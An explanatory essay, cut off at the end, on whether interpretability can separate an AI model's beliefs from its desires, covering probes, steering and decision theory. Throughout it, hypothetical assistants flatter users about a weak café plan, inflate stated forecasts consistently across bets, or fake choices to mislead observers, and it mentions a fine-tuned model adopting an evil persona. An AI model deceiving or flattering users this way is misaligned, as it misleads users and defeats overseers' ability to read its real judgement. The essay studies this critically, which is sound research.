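# Can interpretability tell what a model believes apart from what it wants?

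## Beliefs, desires and what it would mean to find them separately

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained AI systems. Researchers record the numbers a system computes while producing its output and try to work out what those numbers do. One goal is to distinguish what a system takes to be true from what it is trying to bring about.

Suppose a user shows an AI assistant a weak business plan for a café, in which rent alone would take up most of the revenue, and the assistant replies that the plan is sound. The user can't tell from the reply whether the assistant misjudged the plan, or judged it weak and praised it anyway because it favours replies that please the user. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

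A developer would have to repair the two faults differently. An assistant that misjudges plans needs better knowledge or tools, such as more training on company accounts, or a spreadsheet and an instruction to check the cash flow. These wouldn't help with a flatterer, which already has the right forecast and might only learn to flatter more convincingly. Training rewarded it for agreeable answers, so the developer has to stop rewarding them. Changing the rewards does little for an assistant that is merely wrong, which would keep giving the wrong verdict because it believes it. The faults probably also spread differently. Poor judgement about cafés should mostly affect advice about cafés and other small businesses, while a tendency to please people can appear wherever users have hopes, in medicine as much as in business. Further questions to the assistant might expose the fault, but only up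 to a point, because behaviour alone provably does not fully determine an agent's preferences.

### What makes a state a belief or a desire

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in direction of fit: a belief should match the world, while a desire moves someone to make the world match it. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the classic illustration in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but as Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, puts it, if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective changes his list and the shopper changes what is in his basket. The detective's list is like a belief, and the shopper's is like a desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* states the same contrast through success conditions: a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, and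 a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the desirer wants it.

Michael Smith, another philosopher, tried to turn the image into a claim about what beliefs and desires do. Roughly, a belief tends to disappear when its holder perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to survive that perception and move its holder to change things. One could run a similar test on the café assistant by showing it a year of losses from an identical café next door. A belief that the plan is sound ought to disappear, but a wish to please the user ought to remain.

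Sobel and Copp (2001) explain in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* why the test is only a rough one. In one of their examples, Fred is sure it will not rain and stays sure while black clouds roll in. His conviction is stubborn, but it is still a belief. In another, Sue roots for the 49ers only as long as they are winning. She really does want them to win, although the desire disappears at the first sign of defeat. So a state inside a network that ignores contrary evidence could be a stubborn belief, and one that fades under bad news could still be an aim. Sobel and Copp also argue that Smith's proposal is circular, because a perception drives out a belief only if the perceiver believes the perception is accurate.

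Beliefs and desires also produce action only in combination. On the most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. If we know that Jay wants to avoid Sally, we can't predict whether he will go to a party until we also know whether he expects her there. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), quote Robert Stalnaker's definitions of the two states. Someone desires P if they are inclined to act in ways that would bring P about if their beliefs were true. Someone believes P if they are inclined to act in ways that would fulfil their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. Each definition relies on the other, so an observer who revises a guess about the café assistant's beliefs can usually still explain its behaviour by revising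 the guess about its desires.

Some philosophers deny that beliefs and desires are two kinds of state, because they think that wanting something just is believing it good. David Lewis argued that this view leads to inconsistency within standard decision theory, because rational agents revise beliefs and desires by different rules. Defenders of the view have answered with other formulations. The lesson for work on networks is to be careful with the word "good". An assistant might carry a record that a plan is good by a bank's standards, which is a description of the plan. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "evaluative representation" for a record of how favourable an object is to the model itself in its current context. The flattering assistant would have a low value for the plan in the first kind of record and a high value for praising it in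 the second.

### How researchers look inside a network

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Training fixes the model's weights, the permanent settings that govern what each layer does. Activations are the temporary numbers that the layers compute for each input. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the main channel, the residual stream, which is a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A mechanism called attention carries information between positions, so the last token's vector in "The rent exceeds the revenue" can reflect the whole sentence.

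We can think of these vectors as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Every town on a map has a north–south position, whatever its east–west position. Researchers similarly look for directions in activation space along which some property seems to vary, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, or whether a statement is true.

Researchers usually find such a direction with a linear probe. They collect activations from many inputs already known to have or lack the property, then fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score w · h + b is high when the activation vector h comes from an input with the property and low when it does not. The fitted w is the direction. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate probing with Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes on its activations identified each of the sixty-four squares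 as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%, and later work showed that linear probes could do this too.

A probe can score well even if the network does not use the information the probe reads. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe might recover only the history of moves from the activations and learn the rules of Othello during its own training. The probe would then be working out the board state itself, without the model representing it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, therefore require both that a representation carry the information and that the system rely on it.

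To check whether a model relies on information it encodes, researchers intervene while it runs. In steering, they add a multiple of a chosen vector v to an activation h, so that h becomes h + αv. Given the words "I ate these", they can shift the model's representation of "these" from plural towards singular and see whether "apple" becomes more likely relative to "apples". In ablation, they remove the component of h along a unit vector u, so that h becomes h − (h · u)u. Millière and Buckner report that erasing information about grammatical number damages a model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, which is good evidence that the model was using that information.

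### Three meanings of "separate"

A claim that a model's beliefs and desires are separate could mean that researchers can decode each of them. For example, one probe on the café assistant's activations would recover how strong it thinks the plan is, and another would recover how much it wants to give a pleasing reply. The claim could also mean that each has its own direction or its own component of the network, or that researchers can change either without changing the other.

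Decoding is the easiest to achieve, but its results are also the easiest to misread. If the training examples for both probes happen to pair sound plans with welcome replies, both probes can score well by reading the same feature.

Belief and desire can have distinct directions in a model's activations and still be entangled, so that changing one changes the other. In a toy network with two activations, x and y, belief might be x and desire x + y. Both can be decoded perfectly, and their directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are 45 degrees apart. But steering along the belief direction by adding one to x raises both belief and desire by one. A researcher who wants to raise only belief must also subtract one from y. In general, adding αv to the activations shifts a linear probe's score by α(w · v), where w is the probe's weight vector, so the score stays the same only if v is perpendicular to w.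 This holds only at the layer where the researcher makes the edit, because later layers can mix the two again.

Real networks show this kind of entanglement. Beckmann and Butlin review work that found directions in language models for character traits, including sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Steering a model along one of these directions strengthens or weakens the trait. But the directions that different groups have found are not all perpendicular, and they shift together when developers train a model further.

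Independent change is the most demanding of these standards because the model must rely on each state, and editing one must not affect the other. Psychologists call the full demonstration a double dissociation, and it takes two interventions. After the first, the assistant would rate the café plan as weak when it made forecasts, placed bets or calculated privately, but it would keep flattering. The second would stop the flattery without changing the forecast.

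When an edit changes a belief, the requirement to "leave the other as it was" should cover the model's aims but not all of its preferences. Suppose an honest assistant wrongly believes the plan is sound, and an edit corrects that belief. The assistant will now prefer a different reply, because its preference depended on both its aim of being accurate and its belief about the plan. An experiment that counts every changed preference as spillover will therefore find entanglement even in an agent whose beliefs and aims are separate.

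How much separation is needed depends on the job. A monitor that raises an alarm when the assistant's assessment and its reply disagree may need only to decode the assessment reliably, but a developer who wants to remove the flattery without damaging the judgement needs a way to change each independently.

### Whether the words apply at all

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs or desires. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" tempt people to see these systems as more human than they are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. On that view, the café owner never received a verdict at all. Fictionalists accept talk of beliefs and desires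 as a useful pretence. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whom Millière and Buckner's survey places at the realist end, hold that these systems literally answer questions and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines a range of philosophical theories and concludes that almost all of them allow language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act, to have both beliefs and desires.

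Goldstein and Levinstein take an intermediate position. They think the evidence for internal representations is strong, but that it is still an open question whether models have a full psychology of belief and desire. They divide theories of belief and desire into two camps. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough, whatever is going on inside. Representationalists also require internal states with the right content and causal role.

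Recent behavioural evidence supports attributing beliefs to models, at least to strong ones. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers inferred a single degree of belief for each case from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other kind. The predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. However, many of the decision prompts spelled out the stakes, so the result shows that beliefs are steady when people supply the aims, whereas the café problem concerns an aim that nobody stated.

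Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat, because a small change of wording can change what a model does. They offer two possible replies. Each session may create a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, or one stable desire, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the varied outputs, in which case the inconsistency is a sign of lying. The second reply describes the flattering assistant again, and it is hard to see how to confirm it without an independent measure of what the model believes. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the representationalist's question to become easier as people learn more about how these systems work internally. But for a strict interpretationist, if no possible behaviour could distinguish the mistaken assistant from the flattering one, there is nothing further for a probe to discover.

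Experiments can go ahead without settling which theory of belief and desire is correct. In the functional sense, a belief is a state that represents how things are and guides action whatever the goal, and a desire is a state that favours some outcomes over others and moves the system to bring them about. Neither definition implies consciousness. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to these systems, using the prefix to avoid that implication. He has also proposed a programme for reading such attitudes off a network's internals.

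### Which thing holds the belief

"The model" can mean the network, a fixed set of weights that serves many users at once and behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. It can also mean the network as it runs through a single conversation, which Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance. The hardware is a poor candidate, since a conversation may move between data centres and share each chip with many others. Chalmers favours the conversation's thread, which can survive even if the company changes the network partway through.

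It can also mean a persona, the character the network is playing. Beckmann and Butlin define personas as stable sets of dispositions that we can recognise across contexts and interpret as characters with broadly coherent beliefs and values. The default persona is the helpful assistant. Another appeared when researchers trained a model further on insecure code and it began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, as if it had taken on an evil character.

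What a probe reads inside a model depends partly on the character the model is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, a probe trained on the default assistant's choices also predicted those of an evil persona, whose preferences were roughly the opposite. The probe's direction seems to represent what the current character favours. Representations of belief can shift in a similar way. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed role-play conversations to a model and measured which statements it represented as factual at different points. Its representations of generic facts stayed roughly the same, while others changed dramatically. Smolin and Wilder find that a model's degree of belief shifts even within a single problem, as the model reasons through it.

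So if the café owner had first asked the assistant to play a supportive mentor, a probe reading of "sound" might reflect the mentor's opinion. The reading might be different if a lender asked the same network without first giving it a role.

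## What behaviour alone can and cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a complete record of an agent's behaviour does not determine what the agent wants. An observer who knew every reply the café assistant would give to any user about any plan would still need assumptions about how the assistant turns its wants into actions to infer what it wants.

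Armstrong and Mindermann's proof does not depend on the agent being human, though they had people in mind. They were working on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's preferences from their behaviour, often so that it can help them.

### Any aim fits any conduct

The proof treats an agent as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what the agent favours by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The planner p maps a reward function to a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The planner covers everything that determines how the agent acts on what it wants, including skill, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer knows π and has to infer p and R from it.

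The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that outputs π for every reward function, including R.

Suppose a chess player with the white pieces advances two pawns near his king and is checkmated on Black's second move, the fastest checkmate possible. He may have been trying to win and played terribly, or trying to lose and played perfectly. Another hundred games like it would not help, because each would fit both explanations. Offering him money to win would not settle the question either, even if he then started winning. His policy, meaning what he would do in every situation, already includes his response to the offer, and some planner, meaning a way of turning goals into actions, would produce the same behaviour from a wish to lose.

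Not knowing how rational an agent is creates a worse problem than the ambiguities researchers already knew about. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, is harmless because it changes neither the best course of action nor the order of the agent's preferences. Watching an agent in a single environment can leave several reward functions possible, but if the agent acts optimally, watching it in enough environments will narrow them down. If the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is, more environments may not help.

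A wrong guess could also have serious consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that tries to serve someone whose planner it does not know. They use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and others to show that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often find that many explanations fit the same data, just as infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and they usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether simplicity would also rule out implausible explanations of behaviour, such as a planner that ignores its reward function. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They found three pairs of planner and reward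 that are very simple and fit any policy but make no sense as psychology.

| Planner | Reward function | The chess player on this account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent: puts out the same policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and makes his moves anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever move he actually makes, 0 for any other | Loves exactly the moves he makes and is perfectly rational |
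| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever move he actually makes, 0 for any other | Hates exactly the moves he makes and always does what he hates most |

All three pairs in the table are close to the minimum complexity for a pair that fits the policy π. Applying a fitting pair's planner to its reward function gives π, so a program that outputs the pair needs only one short extra instruction to output π. This means no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself. A program for π, in turn, needs only a few more lines to output any of the three pairs, so none of them is much more complex than π.

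A realistic account of a person is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this rather than prove it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner has to specify how strong that effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as rational, and they sometimes change their minds after an argument. The policy alone doesn't provide any of this information, so an observer who insists on the simplest pair will tend to pick one of the absurd ones.

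Even if that argument fails, the reversed pair is still a problem. It consists of the realistic reward with a minus sign in front, and the realistic planner altered to flip the sign of any reward before acting on it. The two changes cancel out, so the policy stays the same. The reversed pair is only a few symbols longer than the realistic one, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an assistant that wants to help from one that wants to do harm but plans for the opposite of what it wants.

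The argument depends on the programming language, because the length of a program does. A language could give the true pair the one-character code "0" and require an enormous program for every other pair. Translating between two languages changes lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like applying a planner, picking a maximum or flipping a sign add only a little length. Which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open question. Still, the restriction seems mild, because ordinary languages easily meet it and a designer would have to know the true pair already to build a language that favours it.

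Other measures of simplicity don't help the observer either. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but it would allow mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

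People still judge one another's aims every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and which they could not have learned from observation alone. For example, if a player groans after being checkmated, most people would infer that the player wanted to win. Such rules probably don't carry over to a language model, because it has learned from human text when a groan is the expected response. The theorem covers only policies, so it leaves open whether examining the mechanism behind a policy would avoid the same limit.

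### Trading belief against desire

We can limit the possibilities by assuming that the agent is rational, meaning that it picks whatever has the highest expected utility given its beliefs. This rules out indifferent and backward planners, but it fits humans badly because their mistakes are systematic. Even if the agent is rational, different combinations of beliefs and desires can still explain the same behaviour.

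Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is very unlikely. But he has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. Her call is rational under either of two explanations. She may want the money and be going by the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as proof that he has the tens.

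The same thing can happen with exact numbers. Anna and Tom are each deciding whether to take an umbrella.

| | Anna | Tom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credence in rain | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Utility of rain without an umbrella | −10 | −4 |
| Utility of carrying an umbrella on a dry day | −1 | −1.6 |
| Utility of the other two outcomes | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility without an umbrella | 0.2 × −10 = −2 | 0.5 × −4 = −2 |
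| Expected utility with an umbrella | 0.8 × −1 = −0.8 | 0.5 × −1.6 = −0.8 |

Anna thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting soaked. Tom thinks rain is as likely as not but minds getting soaked less. Both take an umbrella, and both prefer taking it to leaving it by the same margin.

Offering Anna and Tom more options won't help us tell them apart, because they will rank every possible option in the same order. Tom's utilities are Anna's multiplied by 0.4 if it rains and by 1.6 if it stays dry, which cancels the difference in their probabilities. For example, Anna rates a cheap poncho at −3 in the rain and −0.5 on a dry day. She gives rain a probability of 0.2, so the poncho's expected utility for her is −0.6 − 0.4 = −1. Tom rates it at −1.2 and −0.8 and gives rain a probability of 0.5, so its expected utility for him is also −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.

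Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general recipe. Let p(s) be the agent's credence in each possible state of the world s, and let u(x) be the utility of an outcome x. Now choose any other credences q(s), as long as neither p nor q gives any state a probability of zero, and define new utilities

u_s(x) = [p(s) / q(s)] · u(x).

When an observer calculates expected utility with the new credences, q(s) both multiplies and divides each term, so it cancels and leaves p(s) · u(x). Every option keeps its old expected utility, so Anna's choices are consistent with a credence in rain of 1% or 99%.

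Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, and it troubled them because they had hoped to infer people's beliefs from their bets. In the 1950s Leonard Savage proved that if someone's choices obey certain axioms, exactly one set of credences represents them. But the set is unique only if each prize is worth the same in every state, and Baccelli explains that the choices can't show that it is. Savage's axioms do require a person to rank prizes in the same order in every state, but the rescaled utilities also meet that requirement, since multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number doesn't change their order.

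Baccelli illustrates the point with two currencies. Suppose a bettor doesn't mind whether she wins a given number of dollars if some event happens or the same number if it doesn't. If dollars are worth the same to her either way, she gives the event a probability of 1/2. But suppose also that a euro will trade for one dollar if the event happens and for two dollars if it doesn't. Winning 100 euros if the event happens is then as good to her as winning 50 euros if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that euros, rather than dollars, are worth the same to her either way will conclude that she gives the event a probability of 1/3, and nobody can tell from her bets alone which assumption is right.

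Frank Ramsey tried to avoid this problem by starting from an event the agent doesn't care about in itself. Baccelli argues that this assumes the problem is already solved, because an observer would first need to know that the agent doesn't care about the event.

Economists have looked for other ways to separate credences from utilities. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, set out to derive both together without requiring preferences to match across states. Jacques Drèze and others argued that an observer can separate the two only if the agent can influence which state comes about. Suppose Anna and Tom have no umbrellas, and that leaving early would cut the chance of rain by ten percentage points. Leaving early is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 to Anna but only 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to Tom, so a small inconvenience might deter him but not her. This method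 works only if the observer knows that both believe leaving early cuts the chance of rain by ten points. Baccelli disputes that influence is necessary, and argues that the problem is less severe for agents who follow certain rules other than maximising expected utility. Other theorists would ask people directly what they believe.

For people, a small sum of money is often close enough to a prize worth the same in every state, although even money may be less useful to someone who is ill. Such a prize is much harder to find for a language model, because points offered in a prompt have only the value the model gives them, and that value could change with the state. Researchers who fit utilities to language models' choices have the reverse problem, since they must make assumptions about what the model believes.

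### Recovering beliefs by assigning goals

An experimenter can set the goal of many AI systems instead of guessing it, and this makes a large difference to what can be learned from their behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent receives goals as input and is competent at those up to a certain depth, an observer can work out from its policy how likely each action is to lead to each result. A goal may be to reach some state eventually or at the next step, or it may be a sequence of such targets or a choice between sequences. Its depth is the number of targets in the longest sequence. The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, fixed rules and a route from every state to every other.

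The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose a robot can turn a crank that opens a hatch with probability 0.3. The experimenter gives it two ways to succeed. It can press a green button and then have the hatch open at most r times in ten turns of the crank, or press a red button and then have it open more than r times in ten turns. The button it presses shows which outcome it is aiming for.

Red is the better choice when r is 0, because the hatch will almost certainly open at least once, and green is certain to succeed when r is 10. As r increases, a competent robot therefore switches from red to green once the hatch is more likely than not to open at most r times. Green has a 38% chance when r is 2 and a 65% chance when r is 3, so the robot switches at 3. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the hatch has a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36 of opening on each turn. Using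 a hundred turns instead of ten would narrow the range to about one percentage point.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. The agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent at goals of depth up to n. If P is the true probability of some result and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error is at most about 0.07 for a probability of 0.3, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives the same accuracy if its goals are about nine times as deep. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle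 deeper goals.

Depth matters because one-step choices reveal very little. An agent that cares only about the next moment needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not exactly how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even rough probabilities from such an agent's policy. The umbrella decision is a one-step choice.

Planning, inverse reinforcement learning and the new method each use two of three items (a goal, a model of the world and a policy) to find the third. Planning finds the policy, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal, and the new method finds the model. The observer of the café assistant has only the policy, so cannot use any of them.

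Another limitation is that the method recovers the true probabilities of the world, which match the agent's beliefs only to the extent that the agent succeeds. The theorem does not cover an assistant that misjudges cafés. Richens and colleagues offer a version for fallible agents, which assumes that an agent has a model of the world and is competent as judged by that model. The procedure then recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes, but it still assumes that the agent is pursuing the assigned goal.

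Suppose the robot knows that the probability is 0.3 but privately cares twice as much about green successes as about red ones. It will switch once green's chance passes one third, which happens at r = 2, and an observer will put its belief at about 0.2. This mild preference matters less when the goals are deeper. With a hundred turns, the estimate only falls to about 0.28. But a robot that wants the crank to look reliable can switch at 6 turns out of ten, or at 60 out of a hundred, and its choices will be exactly those of a robot that believes the probability is 0.6. An observer who has tested the crank will know that something is wrong, but won't know whether the robot is mistaken or pretending.

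Language models choose their words partly at random and rarely see everything relevant, but the original proof covers only agents that don't randomise and have full information. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that randomise and to agents that see only part of their world. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half. This limit is needed because, in the crank example, a robot that chose its button by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best robot, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that an agent's choices can reveal its world even if it is competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

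### Known aims in new situations

An agent's behaviour may not show what it believes about a new situation, even if an observer knows what the agent wants and its beliefs have been right in every situation so far. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much behaviour does show about those beliefs. It assumes that the agent maximises a known utility according to its own causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where people have observed it.

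Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. It has learned that A helps 60% of patients and B helps 40%, and how these rates vary with blood pressure. A hospital wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree exactly on all the existing data. For the new patients, one model predicts that A will help 80% and B 20%, while the other predicts 40% for A and 80% for B. Nobody can tell from the AI's record which model it has learned, so nobody can predict which treatment it will choose.

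An observer can still learn something from the record. Before seeing any data, the observer could say only that the AI's estimate of A's advantage over B lies between −1 and 1. The data narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.8. With other data, the whole range might lie above zero, and the observer could then be sure that the AI would choose A. Watching the AI in several environments can narrow the range further. But if the AI learns only that something about its patients has changed, and not how, its earlier behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

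Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour. One is its belief about whether a patient would have done equally well under the same treatment if they had belonged to a different group, which is a common test of fairness. Bellot and colleagues prove that no record of behaviour can rule out that the AI believes its decisions are fair by this test, or show that it believes they are even close to fair.

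All of this assumes that the observer knows the AI's utility. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a notion of health similar but not identical to the doctors' measure. If the AI agrees at least 90% of the time when the doctors' measure shows a good result, the range for A's advantage widens from between −0.4 and 0.8 to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the range returns to between −1 and 1. Partial knowledge of an agent's aims can therefore still be useful, but someone has to supply that knowledge.

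### One degree of belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder, whose study of kidney disease, werewolves and social science experiments came up earlier, give nine language models a version of the assigned-goal test. The models range from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They use 16 prompts for each case. In three, they ask how likely something is, such as a patient having kidney disease. In another, they ask for a decision without mentioning the stakes.

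The other 12 prompts set the stakes in three equivalent ways, at four levels each. At one level, the model is either told to screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20%, offered a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not, or told that missing a case is four times as bad as screening someone needlessly. An agent that maximises its expected score will say yes to all three when its credence is above 20%. In general, a bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking when the credence is above 1/(r + 1).

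The degree of belief that the researchers inferred for each case is a number z between 0 and 1. For each decision prompt they fitted the formula

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(z / (1 − z)), and β is positive, so that a stronger belief makes a yes more likely. Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case. Only z changes from case to case, so if a model had no steady belief about each patient, z inferred from some answers would be a poor guide to the others.

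For highly capable models, one hidden number per case explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers the researchers held back. When the fitting left out a way of describing the stakes, or a whole subject area, predictions for it stayed accurate for the strongest models but got noticeably worse for weaker ones. Adding a second hidden number per case did not improve the predictions. For the best models, asking for a probability captured over 90% of what all the other answers together revealed about the belief.

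The experiment can also show whether models adopt the payoffs they are given. The researchers used α and β to calculate each model's threshold, the degree of belief at which it was equally likely to say yes or no, and compared it with the threshold the prompt implied. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the implied thresholds among the three models they plotted. If it had ignored the stakes, its threshold would have been the same at every level, so this is good evidence that instructed payoffs affect its decisions in roughly the right proportions. Weaker models' thresholds were further from the implied ones and depended on how the prompt described the stakes. These models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

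That reluctance to bet is an example of the umbrella problem in real data. Suppose a bet wins two points or loses one, and a model accepts it only when it reports a probability of winning of at least 1/2, although 1/3 should be enough. The model may believe 1/3 when it reports 1/2, or it may believe what it reports and give a lost point twice the weight the prompt specifies. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models do have degrees of belief but may not hold them as probabilities. They also note that risk aversion could explain the behaviour, and take no position on whether it is irrational.

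A model that follows the payoffs perfectly could still have different beliefs from the ones it reports. The fitting procedure assumes that the probability a model states is, on average, the probability it believes. Suppose a model believes that a patient has a 1/3 chance of having kidney disease but reports 1/2, and counts everything at stake as double if the patient is ill. If a bet wins r points when the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise, the model's expected gain is 2 × r × 1/3 and its expected loss is 2/3. It therefore accepts whenever r is greater than 1, as would an honest model that believes 1/2. The doubled stakes and the inflated report cancel out at all four levels of the bets, and in the prompts about costs too. In the prompts that give a threshold, the model can match the honest one by comparing the threshold with the probability it reports.

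Comparing the model's reports with outcomes would make this story less likely. Suppose half of the patients to whom the model gives a probability of 1/2 turn out to be ill. On the honest reading, the model is accurate, while on the anxious reading, it underestimates the danger and then exaggerates by exactly enough to cancel the error. Most people would reject the anxious reading as far-fetched, and probably rightly, but they would be assuming that the model is competent, as Richens and colleagues do.

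The café owner's assistant is harder to test in this way, because the observer suspects it has a motive to exaggerate. Suppose a researcher asks it for the probability that the café will survive its first year, then offers it bets on the result. It might bet on its real forecast, and the bets would then reveal any exaggeration in the probability it stated. But a bet against the café would also disappoint the owner. If the assistant exaggerates as much in its bets as in its stated forecast, a single degree of belief will fit all of its answers, but it will be the probability the assistant wanted the owner to hear instead of its real forecast.

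## What access to the inside adds in principle

Suppose a researcher reads every line of a chess program's code and finds that it gives higher scores to positions closer to defeat and always moves to the position with the lowest score. The code is consistent with the program wanting to win and keeping track of danger, but also with it wanting to lose and always acting against its own wishes.

Most people would say that the program wants to win, because its calculations bring about that outcome. This seems right, but it relies on a view about what makes a number represent a desire, which isn't in the code. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers only policies, so reading the mechanism can rule out many explanations that no amount of behavioural evidence could. But someone still has to say which parts of the mechanism are beliefs and which are desires.

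Armstrong makes this argument in *Learning human preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong. With black-box access, an observer can run an agent in any situation and record what it does. With white-box access, the observer can also follow its algorithm. What Armstrong calls structured white-box access adds a labelled diagram showing which module holds the beliefs, which holds the preferences and which selects actions. Interpretability researchers often have white-box access to a network, but they lack the labels.

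In Armstrong's diagram, observations flow into a belief module and a preference module, and both feed an action selector. Without the labels, an observer could swap "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing any arrows. The observer could also redraw the boundaries, shrinking both modules to bare wires and counting everything else as the action selector. The result is again the planner that ignores its reward function, and this diagram is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't need to specify where the modules end.

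One commenter on the post objected that splitting an agent into parts usually makes it easier to describe. For example, when hockey teams change ends after the first period, a description that separates a team's aim from its skills only has to change which goal the team is attacking. Armstrong replied that the split giving the shortest description may not be the one that isolates preferences, and that the question needs experiments.

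His own remedy is to add assumptions about what beliefs and preferences do, until only preferences fit the description of a preference. For example, preferences should change much more slowly than beliefs, so observations should affect them less. In people, this difference is usually enough to show that someone has swapped the labels "belief" and "preference". It is less reliable for language models, because their preferences can reverse when they switch personas.

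### Agents with no separate beliefs and desires

Anna and Tom make the same choices about umbrellas for different reasons. If they were computer programs, Anna might store a probability of 0.2 for rain and a utility of −10 for getting soaked, while Tom might store 0.5 and −4. A researcher who could look inside could read the difference. But a third program might store only the expected utilities, −2 for leaving the umbrella at home and −0.8 for taking it. It would also take the umbrella, but there would be no fact about how likely it thinks rain is.

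Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, can produce either design. Imagine two robots that fetch drinks for an office. Button A dispenses coffee, which earns 5 points, and button B dispenses tea, which earns 3. The planning robot learns what each button dispenses and what each drink is worth, then works out which button to press. The scoring robot keeps one score for each button and adjusts it after every press:

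new score = old score + 0.1 × (points earned − old score).

With enough practice, its scores settle at 5 and 3. Both robots now press A every time.

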